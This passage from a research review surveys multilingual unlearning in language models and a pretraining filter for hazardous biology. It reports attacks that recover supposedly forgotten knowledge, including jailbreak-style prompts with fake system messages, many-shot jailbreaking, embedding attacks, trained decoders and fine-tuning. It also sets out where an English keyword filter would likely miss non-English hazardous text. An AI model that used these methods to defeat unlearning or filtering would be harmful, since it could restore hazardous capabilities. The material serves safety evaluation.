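The main score is a p-value for the difference between the unlearned model and a reference model, and a value above 0.1 counts as a pass. (Their January paper describes a comparison with the original model, but their October follow-up, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describes one with a reference model. Only the second description explains the tiny p-values before unlearning.) A pass means that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that none exists, and a higher p-value doesn't mean that the model has forgotten more of the facts.

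The table gives the results for Llama 3, with passes in bold.

| Unlearned in | Tested in English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **0.257** | **0.197** | **0.249** | 0.040 | **0.174** |
| Spanish | **0.182** | **0.271** | **0.193** | below 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | **0.216** | **0.195** | **0.284** | below 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | **0.154** | 0.090 |
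| Hindi in Latin letters | **0.112** | 0.072 | 0.052 | **0.153** | **0.187** |

Forgetting carried over in every direction among the three European languages, but in neither direction between any of them and Hindi in its native script. Unlearning in English lowered the model's general score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28 without removing the facts in Hindi. Translation errors are unlikely to explain these results, because the October paper reports that bilingual reviewers checked 400 items per language and approved 96.5% of the Hindi ones.

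Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu found that Hindi was similarly isolated when they used gradient ascent on all layers. Unlearning in Hindi alone cut chemistry accuracy in Hindi from 64% to 2% and left it unchanged in the other six languages. MUTE also blocked the Hindi answers, but its near-zero scores wouldn't necessarily pass Lizzo and Heck's test, which also penalises a model for doing worse than the reference.

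Using a newer model, Llama 4, helped only a little. Unlearning in English raised the p-value in Hindi to 0.085, which still fails, while the result for Hindi in Latin letters fell from a pass to a narrow failure at 0.095. Unlearning in several languages together raised the Hindi p-value to 0.123, which passes. But those languages apparently included Hindi in Latin letters, so the model may have forgotten the facts in Hindi only because it had unlearned them in Latin letters.

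UNLEARN spread forgetting further than any other method in the study. After unlearning in English, it was the only one of seven methods to pass in Spanish on Llama 3, Mixtral or Aya 23. But the other six had also failed in English, and a method that fails in the language of unlearning is unlikely to work in another. The comparison therefore doesn't show that UNLEARN transfers better for the same amount of forgetting. Lizzo and Heck deliberately chose the hardest setting. When the forget set was half as large, negative preference optimisation passed easily in English, with a p-value of 0.63, so comparing transfer at that size would have been fairer.

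### What the shared subspace contains

The study separates the parameters that encode the facts into a part shared by all the languages and a part specific to each. Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language while preserving its general ability. Removing the part specific to one language made the model forget only in that language. Lizzo and Heck take this as causal evidence that facts are stored mainly in a shared form, with smaller parts tied to a language's script and grammar.

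This is the best direct support for targeting what the languages share, although the paper gives the results only in a chart. The researchers found the shared part by comparing the subspaces of all the languages, so the experiment doesn't test whether forgetting reaches a language for which the developer has no examples. The method is closer to unlearning in every language than to unlearning in English and hoping the effect spreads.

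The results for the language-specific parts also call for caution, because a model can pass the forgetting test in Italian, for example, while the shared form of the fact remains available in every other language.

Lizzo and Heck did not examine the unlearned model's activations or try to recover the facts. They are more cautious in their October paper, where they distinguish a model that behaves as if it has forgotten from one in which the information is inaccessible. They propose testing in three stages, first on the original questions, then in other languages and wordings, and finally against deliberate attempts at recovery. Their experiments reach the second stage. They say that even passing the third would not certify that the information is gone.

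### Erased or hidden

Doshi and Stickland provide the closest evidence on whether editing middle layers erases knowledge. They fine-tuned a Zephyr-7B model on ordinary web text after RMU had edited it near layer 9, the layer MUTE selects in Llama, and this restored nearly all of the model's biology knowledge. That knowledge came from the model's original training, whereas MUTE removed newly memorised answers, which may be easier to delete. MUTE also changes one layer, while the earlier version of RMU changed three. Neither difference gives much reason to think that MUTE erases knowledge that RMU would leave recoverable.

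*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of RMU and negative preference optimisation, classing both as erasure. It introduces a method for reading answers from inside models even when their output conceals them. After either kind of unlearning, the readings fell to the level for facts the model had never learned. But the paper counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of it. Such knowledge is effectively erased for someone who can only type questions, but it may only be hidden from someone who has downloaded the model. Xiang and colleagues restored more than half of what negative preference optimisation had suppressed in Gemma without changing any parameters, though not with a prompt.

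Whether inner readings can settle the question depends on how powerful they are. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how knowledge can be present in a model's activations but invisible in its output. The final step computes a score for each word as V = WR + b, where R is the last layer's activations and W and b are fixed numbers. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises every word's score by the same amount, give or take ε. Turning scores into probabilities cancels a change common to all words, so information stored along v barely affects what the model writes. If S is the sensitive fact and μ its average effect on R along v, then under the paper's assumptions:

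information about S in the output ≤ ε² · variance of μ

information about S in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) measures how much μ varies between facts, and τ² is the amount of random variation along v. N(μ) can be zero however large τ² is. The logit lens relies on the same final step, so it would miss the same variation, and a near-zero reading like MUTE's can't rule out hidden knowledge of this kind.

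The theorem shows only that such hiding is possible, but experiments in the same paper suggest that it happens. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer on part of the forget set, then used the decoders to generate answers to the remaining questions. The decoders recovered substantial knowledge from models that seemed to have forgotten it on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark of news and books). When asked for the year of an event in a news story, a model unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

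RMU had looked robust to linear probes, but the new decoders revealed severe leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain that unlearning can make a model fail every multiple-choice question by disturbing how it ranks a few letters, while its activations still contain enough information to write the full answer. MUTE's tests rely on multiple-choice questions.

A trained decoder can also overstate what a model knows, by learning from its own training examples or by guessing well. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy gives a lower limit on what the activations contain, and only when compared with a suitable baseline. For unlearning, the natural baseline is the same decoder applied to a model that never learned the facts. Clearly beating this baseline shows that knowledge survived, but failing to beat it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a stronger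 decoder might still succeed.

MUTE shows that changing one well-chosen layer can block memorised answers in seven languages, four of which it never used for unlearning. It is still unclear whether the change erased the answers, and the evidence on RMU suggests that it probably didn't. To find out, researchers would need to attempt the kind of recovery that Doshi and Stickland or Xiang and colleagues tried, using both a model edited in its middle layers and a copy that never learned the answers, and test both in every language. If the edited model regained the answers much faster than the copy could learn them, that would show the edit had only hidden them.

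## Why some studies find little leakage

Some researchers have asked unlearned models translated questions and recovered almost nothing. A low score doesn't always mean that unlearning in English also removed the knowledge in other languages, so it doesn't by itself show that developers can unlearn in English alone. The model may never have known the facts in the other language, or the scoring may have missed correct answers.

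### Forty questions in seven languages

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 invented authors and then trained it to forget two of them. They made four unlearned models, one each with negative preference optimisation, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers. They then translated the 40 questions about the two authors into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. An automatic check that translated each question back into English rejected one of the 280 translations. The four models gave 1,116 responses to the rest, and 33 of these responses (2.95%) counted as leaks.

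Adversarial prompts in English succeeded far more often. A second model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as appeals to authority and fake system messages, and rewrote the ones that failed. Depending on the unlearning method, these prompts succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

Gupta and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. For the English prompts, a judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, seven of which had been counted as successes, and found that two of those seven were wrong. One named an architect and a journalist as the parents of an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer. The English success rates may therefore be too high, and there is no reference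 model for measuring how often such false successes occur.

For the translated questions, a response counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a response and the reference answer share in the same order, so it could miss a correct answer written in a different language from the reference. The paper describes translating the questions but does not give the language of the reference answers, which TOFU supplies in English. If they stayed in English, a perfect answer in Arabic script would score zero. If the researchers translated them, a correct English answer to an Arabic question would score close to zero.

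The leak rates by language look as if the answers were compared with English text. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A German or Spanish answer can share an author's name and some short words with an English reference. Farashah and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with far more knowledge surviving in Hindi and Arabic than in French. The German rate was also exactly 10% for all four methods, which suggests that it depended more on the questions than on the unlearning.

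The model may also have known few of the facts in other languages before unlearning. It apparently learned about the authors only in English, and the paper gives no scores on the translated questions from before unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports pre-unlearning scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which also learned the facts in English. It scored 93 in English but only 15 in Russian, 14 in Chinese, 11 in German and 10 in Turkish. Even if the forgetting had not spread to those four languages, tests in them would have found little leakage. This varies by model, since Gemma-2-9B did well in German after learning such facts in English.

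Thorough forgetting is unlikely to explain the low rate, because in English even the plainest of the eight prompt styles, which asked for a full factual answer, succeeded at least 77.5% of the time. It would be odd if unlearning had removed the facts more completely from Arabic than from English. Asking the model the same 279 translated questions before unlearning would show how much it could have leaked.

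### Real people in Spanish and French

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found little leakage in a test on real people. Llama-2-7B-chat knew about these people from its original training, so the test resembles unlearning hazardous knowledge more closely than a test on invented authors does.

Their method extends Eldan and Russinovich's work on the Harry Potter novels. They give the model a person's Wikipedia page with another name substituted, collect its predictions for each next word, and put the original name back into those predictions. They average the predictions over 20 substitute names and train the model to reproduce the average, which contains almost nothing specific to the real person.

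The table shows how well four approaches prevented the model from disclosing information about two people it had to forget. Higher scores are better. Many-shot jailbreaking puts up to 100 answered questions about other people before the real question. The embedding attack adds optimised numbers to the model's input so that its reply starts cooperatively.

| Approach | English | Spanish | French | Many-shot jailbreaking | Embedding attack |
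|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' method | 86.4 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 75.8 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 60.1 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 82.9 | 90.1 | 84.9 | 5.0 | 29.7 |

Translation lowered the score by at most about seven points for any of the eight approaches in the study. Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods also work in other languages and that the two attacks are stronger than translation. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' comparison and Lynch and colleagues' finding that changing the test format in English recovered more than translating the prompts.

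The scores give only limited evidence that knowledge was removed in Spanish and French. Liu and colleagues chose questions that Llama 2 could answer in English, but don't report how many it could answer in Spanish or French before unlearning. Their score is the harmonic mean of a privacy rating by GPT-4 and one minus the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. If a correct Spanish answer shares no words with an English reference, the second part is 1, and the combined score would be 0.82 even with a privacy rating of 0.7.

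Other researchers, including Farashah and colleagues, also find that forgetting spreads well from English to Spanish or French, so the studies may not conflict. A small test in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests that even related languages can differ. After Llama-3.2-1B unlearned one simple fact, about half the effect carried over to languages with similar words, but the effect was weak in Portuguese and Russian.

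### Correct answers in an unexpected language

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a case where scoring answers by their wording gave badly wrong results, described in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*. They invented 40 people, wrote seven questions about each, and translated everything except the names into German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained Llama 2 and Qwen2-7B on all five versions until both answered almost perfectly, then used gradient ascent or gradient difference to unlearn some of the people in English only.

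After unlearning, Qwen2 answered nearly every question in Chinese, a problem known as language confusion. As a result, its word-overlap score was zero in English, German and Russian and almost zero in Korean, but not in Chinese. Unlearning therefore seemed to have removed everything, including information about the people the model was supposed to retain.

To measure this, Hwang and colleagues split each answer into overlapping fragments of length n and identify the language of each fragment. Their language-mixing score, N-Mix, is:

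N-Mix = 100 × (fragments not in the question's language / all fragments), averaged over n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

The score runs from 0 for an answer entirely in the question's language to 100 for one entirely in another language. ChatGPT also judged whether each answer contained the correct information, whatever its language. The table shows Qwen2's results after English-only unlearning with gradient difference.

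| Language of the question | Word overlap, facts to forget | N-Mix | Judged correct, facts to forget | Judged correct, facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0 | 64% | 94% |
| English | 0.00 | 100 | 43% | 90% |
| German | 0.00 | 100 | 43% | 90% |
| Korean | 0.00 | 96 | 64% | 94% |
| Russian | 0.00 | 100 | 36% | 92% |

The word-overlap score failed most clearly on the facts the model was meant to keep. By that score, Qwen2 appeared to have lost all of them in English, but the judge found that 90% of its answers were still correct. A score near zero on retained facts is therefore a useful warning that the score may be unreliable.

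How much of the forgotten knowledge survived is less certain. The percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the forget set probably had only 14 questions about two people. Gender, religion and education each had just two or three possible values, and random guessing would get about 20% of the questions right. There is no reference model for comparison.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that language confusion gives the model an easy way to satisfy the training objective. A model that closely associates English words with Chinese ones can avoid the English answer by switching to Chinese, whereas a model that is proficient mainly in English has to use different English words. Llama 2 fits this explanation, with an average N-Mix score of 0.27 compared with Qwen2's 79.14.

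They tested the idea on Llama 3.1, a more multilingual model, with new data in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. After English-only unlearning, it answered English questions in Spanish, with an N-Mix score of 99.14 compared with 3.72 for Llama 2. It mostly answered questions in the other four languages in the language of the question. In both multilingual models, the replacement language was the one whose internal representations were most similar to those of English. This supports the explanation, although two models are a small sample.

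Language confusion almost disappeared when the models unlearned the facts in all five languages. It was also nearly absent when Qwen2 had learned the facts only in English (N-Mix score of 0.13), so it probably doesn't explain the low leakage that Gupta and colleagues found. Language confusion may matter more for hazardous biology, which models learn from texts in many languages.

### Following each fact across languages

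Judging answers by meaning fixes the scoring, but averaging each language separately can still hide leakage. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly in English and half in Hindi. Someone who tries both languages can obtain only half the facts if the model answers the same questions correctly in each, but all of them if the two halves don't overlap.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore score each fact across languages. They wrote 19 questions in ten languages about each of 200 invented people. Llama-3.1-8B learned and unlearned the facts in eight of the languages, and Afrikaans and Spanish were used only for testing. A translation model translated each answer into English, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it matched the correct one.

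The Knowledge Persistence Score looks at facts that seem forgotten in one language and measures how many survive in others:

persistence from language a to language b = (facts forgotten in a but still answered correctly in b) / (facts forgotten in a)

Even unlearning in eight languages at once left many facts that disappeared in one language but not in another. The persistence score measures this effect. If a model fails on 30 facts in English but answers 6 of them correctly in Hindi, the persistence from English to Hindi is 0.20, and the full score averages this over all the comparison languages. After negative preference optimisation on 1% of the people, the score averaged 0.15 in the other unlearning languages and 0.10 in Afrikaans and Spanish. When the model had to forget 3%, the averages were 0.37 and 0.12.

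The Knowledge Separability Score measures how well unlearning distinguishes facts to forget from facts to keep. Each fact gets a forgetting score, the share of languages in which the model fails to give it (a second version uses the probability of the right answer instead). The main version of the separability score is the chance that a randomly chosen fact to forget has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen fact to keep, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no distinction, and 1 means perfect separation. The best result for any method, again with 1% of the people to forget, was 0.99 in the unlearning languages but 0.76 in Afrikaans and Spanish.

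Neither score uses a reference model, and each can mislead on its own. A model that produces only gibberish gets a perfect persistence score of zero. A model that never knew the facts in Afrikaans gets a separability score near 0.5 in that language, although it has nothing to leak. The lower separability in the held-out languages may therefore partly reflect how little the model knew in them, which would also fit their low persistence scores.

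### Facts to forget everywhere or in one language

Some unlearning requests apply to every language, while others might apply to only one. The CLLPU benchmark (Cross-Lingual and Language-Bound Protocol for LLM Unlearning), introduced in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tests these separately. It has 500 facts that a model should forget in every language and 300 that it should forget in one language but keep in the other nine. Hazardous knowledge clearly should be forgotten in every language.

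The facts come from Wikipedia articles about events after the release of Llama 3.1, the model tested. Each fact to forget has a similar fact to keep, for example one about Hurricane Helene and one about Hurricane Milton. Comparing the two makes it easier to see whether unlearning removed a particular fact or damaged the whole subject.

None of the six unlearning methods confined forgetting to one language. Even gradient difference, which preserved the most, reduced average word overlap from 0.81 to 0.18 in the languages that should have kept the facts. Most leakage studies examine the opposite problem, in which forgetting doesn't spread far enough across languages.

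For facts that the model should forget in every language, the benchmark provides stronger evidence of low leakage than Gupta and colleagues or Liu and colleagues do. The model first learned every fact in all ten languages, then unlearned the chosen facts only in English. The table gives average scores from a judge model, where 1 means every answer was correct.

| Model | To forget, English | To forget, nine other languages | To keep, English | To keep, nine other languages |
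|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Reference model | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

After all three methods, the average score on facts to forget was lower than the reference model's, even in the nine languages not used for unlearning. Similarity to English can't explain this result, because the nine include Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Chinese. General damage to the model can't explain it either, at least for SimNPO, which lowered the score in other languages from 0.77 to 0.09 on facts to forget but only from 0.77 to 0.64 on facts to keep.

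This seems to conflict with Skow and colleagues' finding that models that had learned facts in six languages kept most of their access to them in the other five after unlearning with SimNPO in English. The strength of the unlearning may explain much of the difference. Skow and colleagues stopped each run close to the reference model's level in English, whereas the CLLPU runs went well below it. More aggressive unlearning apparently spreads further and does some damage to related facts in other languages. Stopping the CLLPU runs at the same point would test this explanation directly.

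Unlearning was also unusually effective when done in English. Gradient ascent in English removed the facts almost completely in every language, but gradient ascent in Arabic left an average word overlap of 0.22 in the other languages. The judge's scores cover only English unlearning, and leakage in one language could be much higher than the nine-language average.

### What a sound test should report

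Researchers should test the model in each language before unlearning, using the same questions and scoring as afterwards. They should report the languages in which the model could barely answer the questions before unlearning, but exclude them from any average meant to show successful forgetting.

The scoring has to accept a correct answer in any language. *Knowledge Beyond Language* translates answers before judging them, while *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* uses a multilingual model to check whether the answer and the reference logically imply each other. General similarity of meaning is too loose a standard. In CLLPU, the correct answers to paired questions about different events had an average similarity of about 0.5 on a scale where identical answers score 1. CLLPU also leaves its judge model out of the main comparison because the judge may be stricter in some languages than in others.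 Researchers who use a judge model should check a sample of its decisions in each language.

The test also needs a reference model as its baseline. On CLLPU, the reference model had an average word overlap of 0.21, so a score of 0.15 after unlearning doesn't indicate leakage. A reference model is rarely available for real virology, and the score expected from guessing is a weaker substitute.

The report should also give the result for the worst language, because an attacker can choose the language. After unlearning with gradient difference, the average word overlap across CLLPU's 90 pairs of different languages was 0.14, below the reference model's. Yet after unlearning in Bengali, the overlap in English was 0.52. Researchers should retest the worst language with new questions, especially if the first test had only 40 questions per language, because one answer then changes the score by 2.5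 percentage points.

People who know the languages should check the translations. For CLLPU, such reviewers read 2,000 translated questions and answers after several rounds of automatic checks, and found that all of them kept the original meaning. Specialised biology would need reviewers who also know the subject.

Varying the language of the answer separately from the language of the question also helps. On CLLPU, telling unlearned models to answer in a different language from the question reduced average word overlap on forgotten facts from 0.07 to 0.02. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, by contrast, asking for answers in the language the model had learned the facts in recovered more of them. The CLLPU model had learned each fact in all ten languages, so switching gave it no such advantage.

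*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* recommends that researchers state which methods of extracting the information they tested. By that standard, Gupta and colleagues could claim only that plain questions in seven languages rarely produced answers worded like the reference answers.

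## An English filter for biological hazard text: the Deep Ignorance models

Unlearning may hide knowledge without erasing it, which is the main argument for keeping hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI (a non-profit research lab), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch with and without a filter for hazardous biology. The filtered models learned much less of the targeted biology and were hard to retrain on it. But the team built the filter from English papers and applied it to largely English text, so the results provide little evidence about other languages.

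### Building the filter

The filter targets the same stand-in for hazardous knowledge as WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues started with the 24,453 biomedical papers that Li and colleagues supplied as WMDP's forget set. They set some aside for testing and used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in everyday text from the other 15,231. They then used Llama to classify whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, many of them ordinary, such as "memory B cells" and "viral evolution".

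A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in the training data, and the rest go to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model ModernBERT-Large, which scores how likely each is to contain the unwanted biology. The classifier learned from 198,184 documents, including the forget papers, general biology papers and web pages that Llama had labelled. Since hazardous knowledge could also appear outside journals, Llama rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles to vary the examples.

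The classifier reads a long document in pieces and removes the whole document if any piece scores above just 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The keyword search needs very little computing power, and the full filter added less than 1% to the computation for training a model.

On test documents drawn from the scientific papers and their rewritten versions, the keyword list had a recall of 98.0%, and about 58% of the documents it flagged were on the unwanted subject. Recall rose slightly, to 98.2%, when the researchers added web pages to the test, but they had taken those pages only from documents the list had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them. The recall figure therefore applies to scientific papers and text derived from them, and does not measure how much the list misses on the web. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the conference version of the paper that they did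 not measure the filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would be too difficult.

### How much text it removed

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, an English-language collection of web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a phase called annealing, were split evenly between web pages and more specialised text, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice tasks.

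O'Brien and colleagues focus on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter works the same way in the main phase but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96%. In both versions, the keyword list alone determined which documents were removed in the main phase, which made up about 91% of training.

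Most of the removed documents were probably harmless. When the researchers raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5 and used it in both phases, the filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed. Even the weak filter discarded a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament. One general reason for such losses, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

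### Biological knowledge and general ability

Scores on WMDP's multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without being given the question, leaving 868. They also used a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the options together. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

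For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model after training. Like RMU, this method scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. The table shows accuracy on both biology tests and the average on four tests of general ability. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models, lists the same scores for more variants.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General ability |
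|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| The same, with the threshold at 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Circuit breaking only | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |

Both main filters brought the cloze score close to chance, but the multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above chance. The filtered models may have kept some knowledge or found clues in the answer options. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain why they scored lower than the unfiltered model. When the researchers trained filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 100,000 practice documents with multiple-choice questions, each gained about two points and the gap between them remained.

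General ability hardly changed. The weak filter appears to improve it, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Training on multiple-choice questions also changed LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, so the gain is probably not meaningful. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

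The unfiltered model didn't have much biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72%. A filter that works on a weak model could leave more hazardous knowledge in one that learns more from each document.

Raising the filter's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 let more borderline documents through and, on both tests, brought back about a third of the knowledge that the stricter version had kept out. This suggests that a model can learn from the documents a filter lets through, even when the filter has removed many others on the same subject. The evidence is rough, because the comparison is between single training runs and a score on 868 questions has a sampling error of between one and two points.

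### Resistance to further training

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP forget papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. According to EleutherAI, the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered level after a little of this training.

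Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text not specific to biology also undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is consistent with circuit breaking hiding knowledge that the filtered models never acquired. Doshi and Stickland had seen RMU fail in the same way.

The result depends on whether the forget papers contain the information needed to answer the WMDP questions, and Hu and colleagues doubt that they do for much of the benchmark. Fine-tuning on the papers can't restore an answer they lack, so missing answers make the model look more resistant than it is. But these doubts apply mainly to cybersecurity, and Li and colleagues used some of the biology papers to write the questions, so the objection weakens the result only slightly.

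O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the figure of 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, but anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since WMDP's papers and questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Later results differ on how hard it is to restore removed knowledge by fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by repeatedly interrupting pretraining to push the model away from medical text. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a merely filtered one to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could reverse filtering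 fairly easily. Its models process protein sequences, not ordinary language, so the durability of filtering may vary with the kind of data.

### Hazardous text supplied by the user

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's parameters, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 forget papers. The closed-book version gave a model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer.

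The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore still help someone interpret hazardous text it finds. The researchers note that a person with the same search engine could find the text without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

Circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But after fine-tuning on the forget papers, every model did well on the open-book questions, whatever combination of safeguards it had.

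All the abstracts and questions were in English. A multilingual model could presumably also use a Russian or Chinese paper that someone pasted into the prompt. Perfectly filtering the training data in every language would not prevent this, because the model would receive the paper only after training.

### What the appendix observed about language

An appendix to the 2026 version of the paper covers the documents the filter removed. One, from a collection of practice tasks called Flan, is a set of exercises in translating English sentences into French. The longest sentence is about monitoring droughts. O'Brien and colleagues classify the document's removal as an obvious mistake and suggest that Flan's many translation exercises may cause such mistakes. They call this a confounder because the classifier was trained only on English text.

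Their remark is about harmless text that the filter wrongly removed. They did not look for hazardous documents in other languages that the filter missed, and they report none. They also did not test whether the French text caused the mistake. The document must have matched two listed terms before the classifier saw it, and the low threshold also removed plenty of harmless English text.

*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, gives a separate reason to doubt that the classifier would work in other languages. The paper covers only English and warns that the work is "not directly applicable to other languages". The drought example suggests that the classifier might remove too much foreign text, but it could equally remove too little. It also reviews only documents that the keyword list has flagged, so it cannot catch a Russian document that the list misses.

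### An English keyword list and a Russian or Chinese paper

O'Brien and colleagues did not test the keyword list on papers in other languages, so what follows is inference from a random sample of 100 listed terms that they published.

Some terms would match in any language. Biologists everywhere write species names in Latin, so a Russian or Chinese paper on the tiger mosquito would probably include *Aedes albopictus*, which is on the list. The same goes for many gene and protein symbols, such as S100A8, and for the brand names of laboratory kits. By a rough count, about a quarter of the 100 sampled terms are names or codes that a Russian or Chinese author would probably write in Latin letters.

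The rest are English words or phrases, so the list would not match "memory B cells" or "viral evolution" written in Russian. The entry "MOLT-3 cells" would also miss its Russian equivalent, which keeps the code but translates "cells". Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that looks for terms between spaces might miss a Latin name printed directly beside Chinese characters.

The rule that a document needs two matches makes length important. Suppose that an English document contains N different listed terms, and that each has a one-in-four chance of surviving translation into Russian, independently of the others. The chance that at least two survive is:

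P(at least two) = 1 − (3/4)^N − N · (1/4) · (3/4)^(N−1)

This gives about 6% for a document with two listed terms, 26% for one with four and 76% for one with ten. In real documents, matches are not independent, since a paper full of gene symbols will have many and a general discussion may have none. But the calculation suggests the list would catch many long technical papers and miss most short or less technical texts.

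Many Russian and Chinese journals also print an English abstract with each paper, and the reference list often includes English titles. Two listed terms in either would be enough to flag the whole paper. Lecture notes, textbook chapters and forum posts usually have neither, so an English keyword list is probably weakest on informal and teaching material, which tends to spell out methods for beginners.

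### How missed documents add up

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a multilingual training collection contains 100,000 hazardous documents, 10% of them not in English. As in the earlier example with Russian documents, the filter's recall is 95% in English and 10% in other languages.

| Language | Hazardous documents | Recall | Removed | Left in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 95% | 85,500 | 4,500 |
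| Other languages | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 86.5% | 86,500 | 13,500 |

Two thirds of the remaining documents are not in English. A developer who tested the filter only in English would expect about 5,000 documents to remain, but the true number is 13,500. Better English filtering would not help much, because raising English recall from 95% to 99% would remove another 3,600 documents and still leave 9,900.

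The 10% figure is a guess, and recall could be higher for technical papers, given the Latin names. But with these proportions, most of the remaining documents are in other languages whenever recall in those languages is below 55%.

The 9,000 documents may add little knowledge if they repeat what the 4,500 English ones contain. But O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts, and not for toxic language, because precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data. If so, a few detailed documents in a language other than English could be enough for a model to learn the hazardous material.

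### Why an English collection can't settle the question

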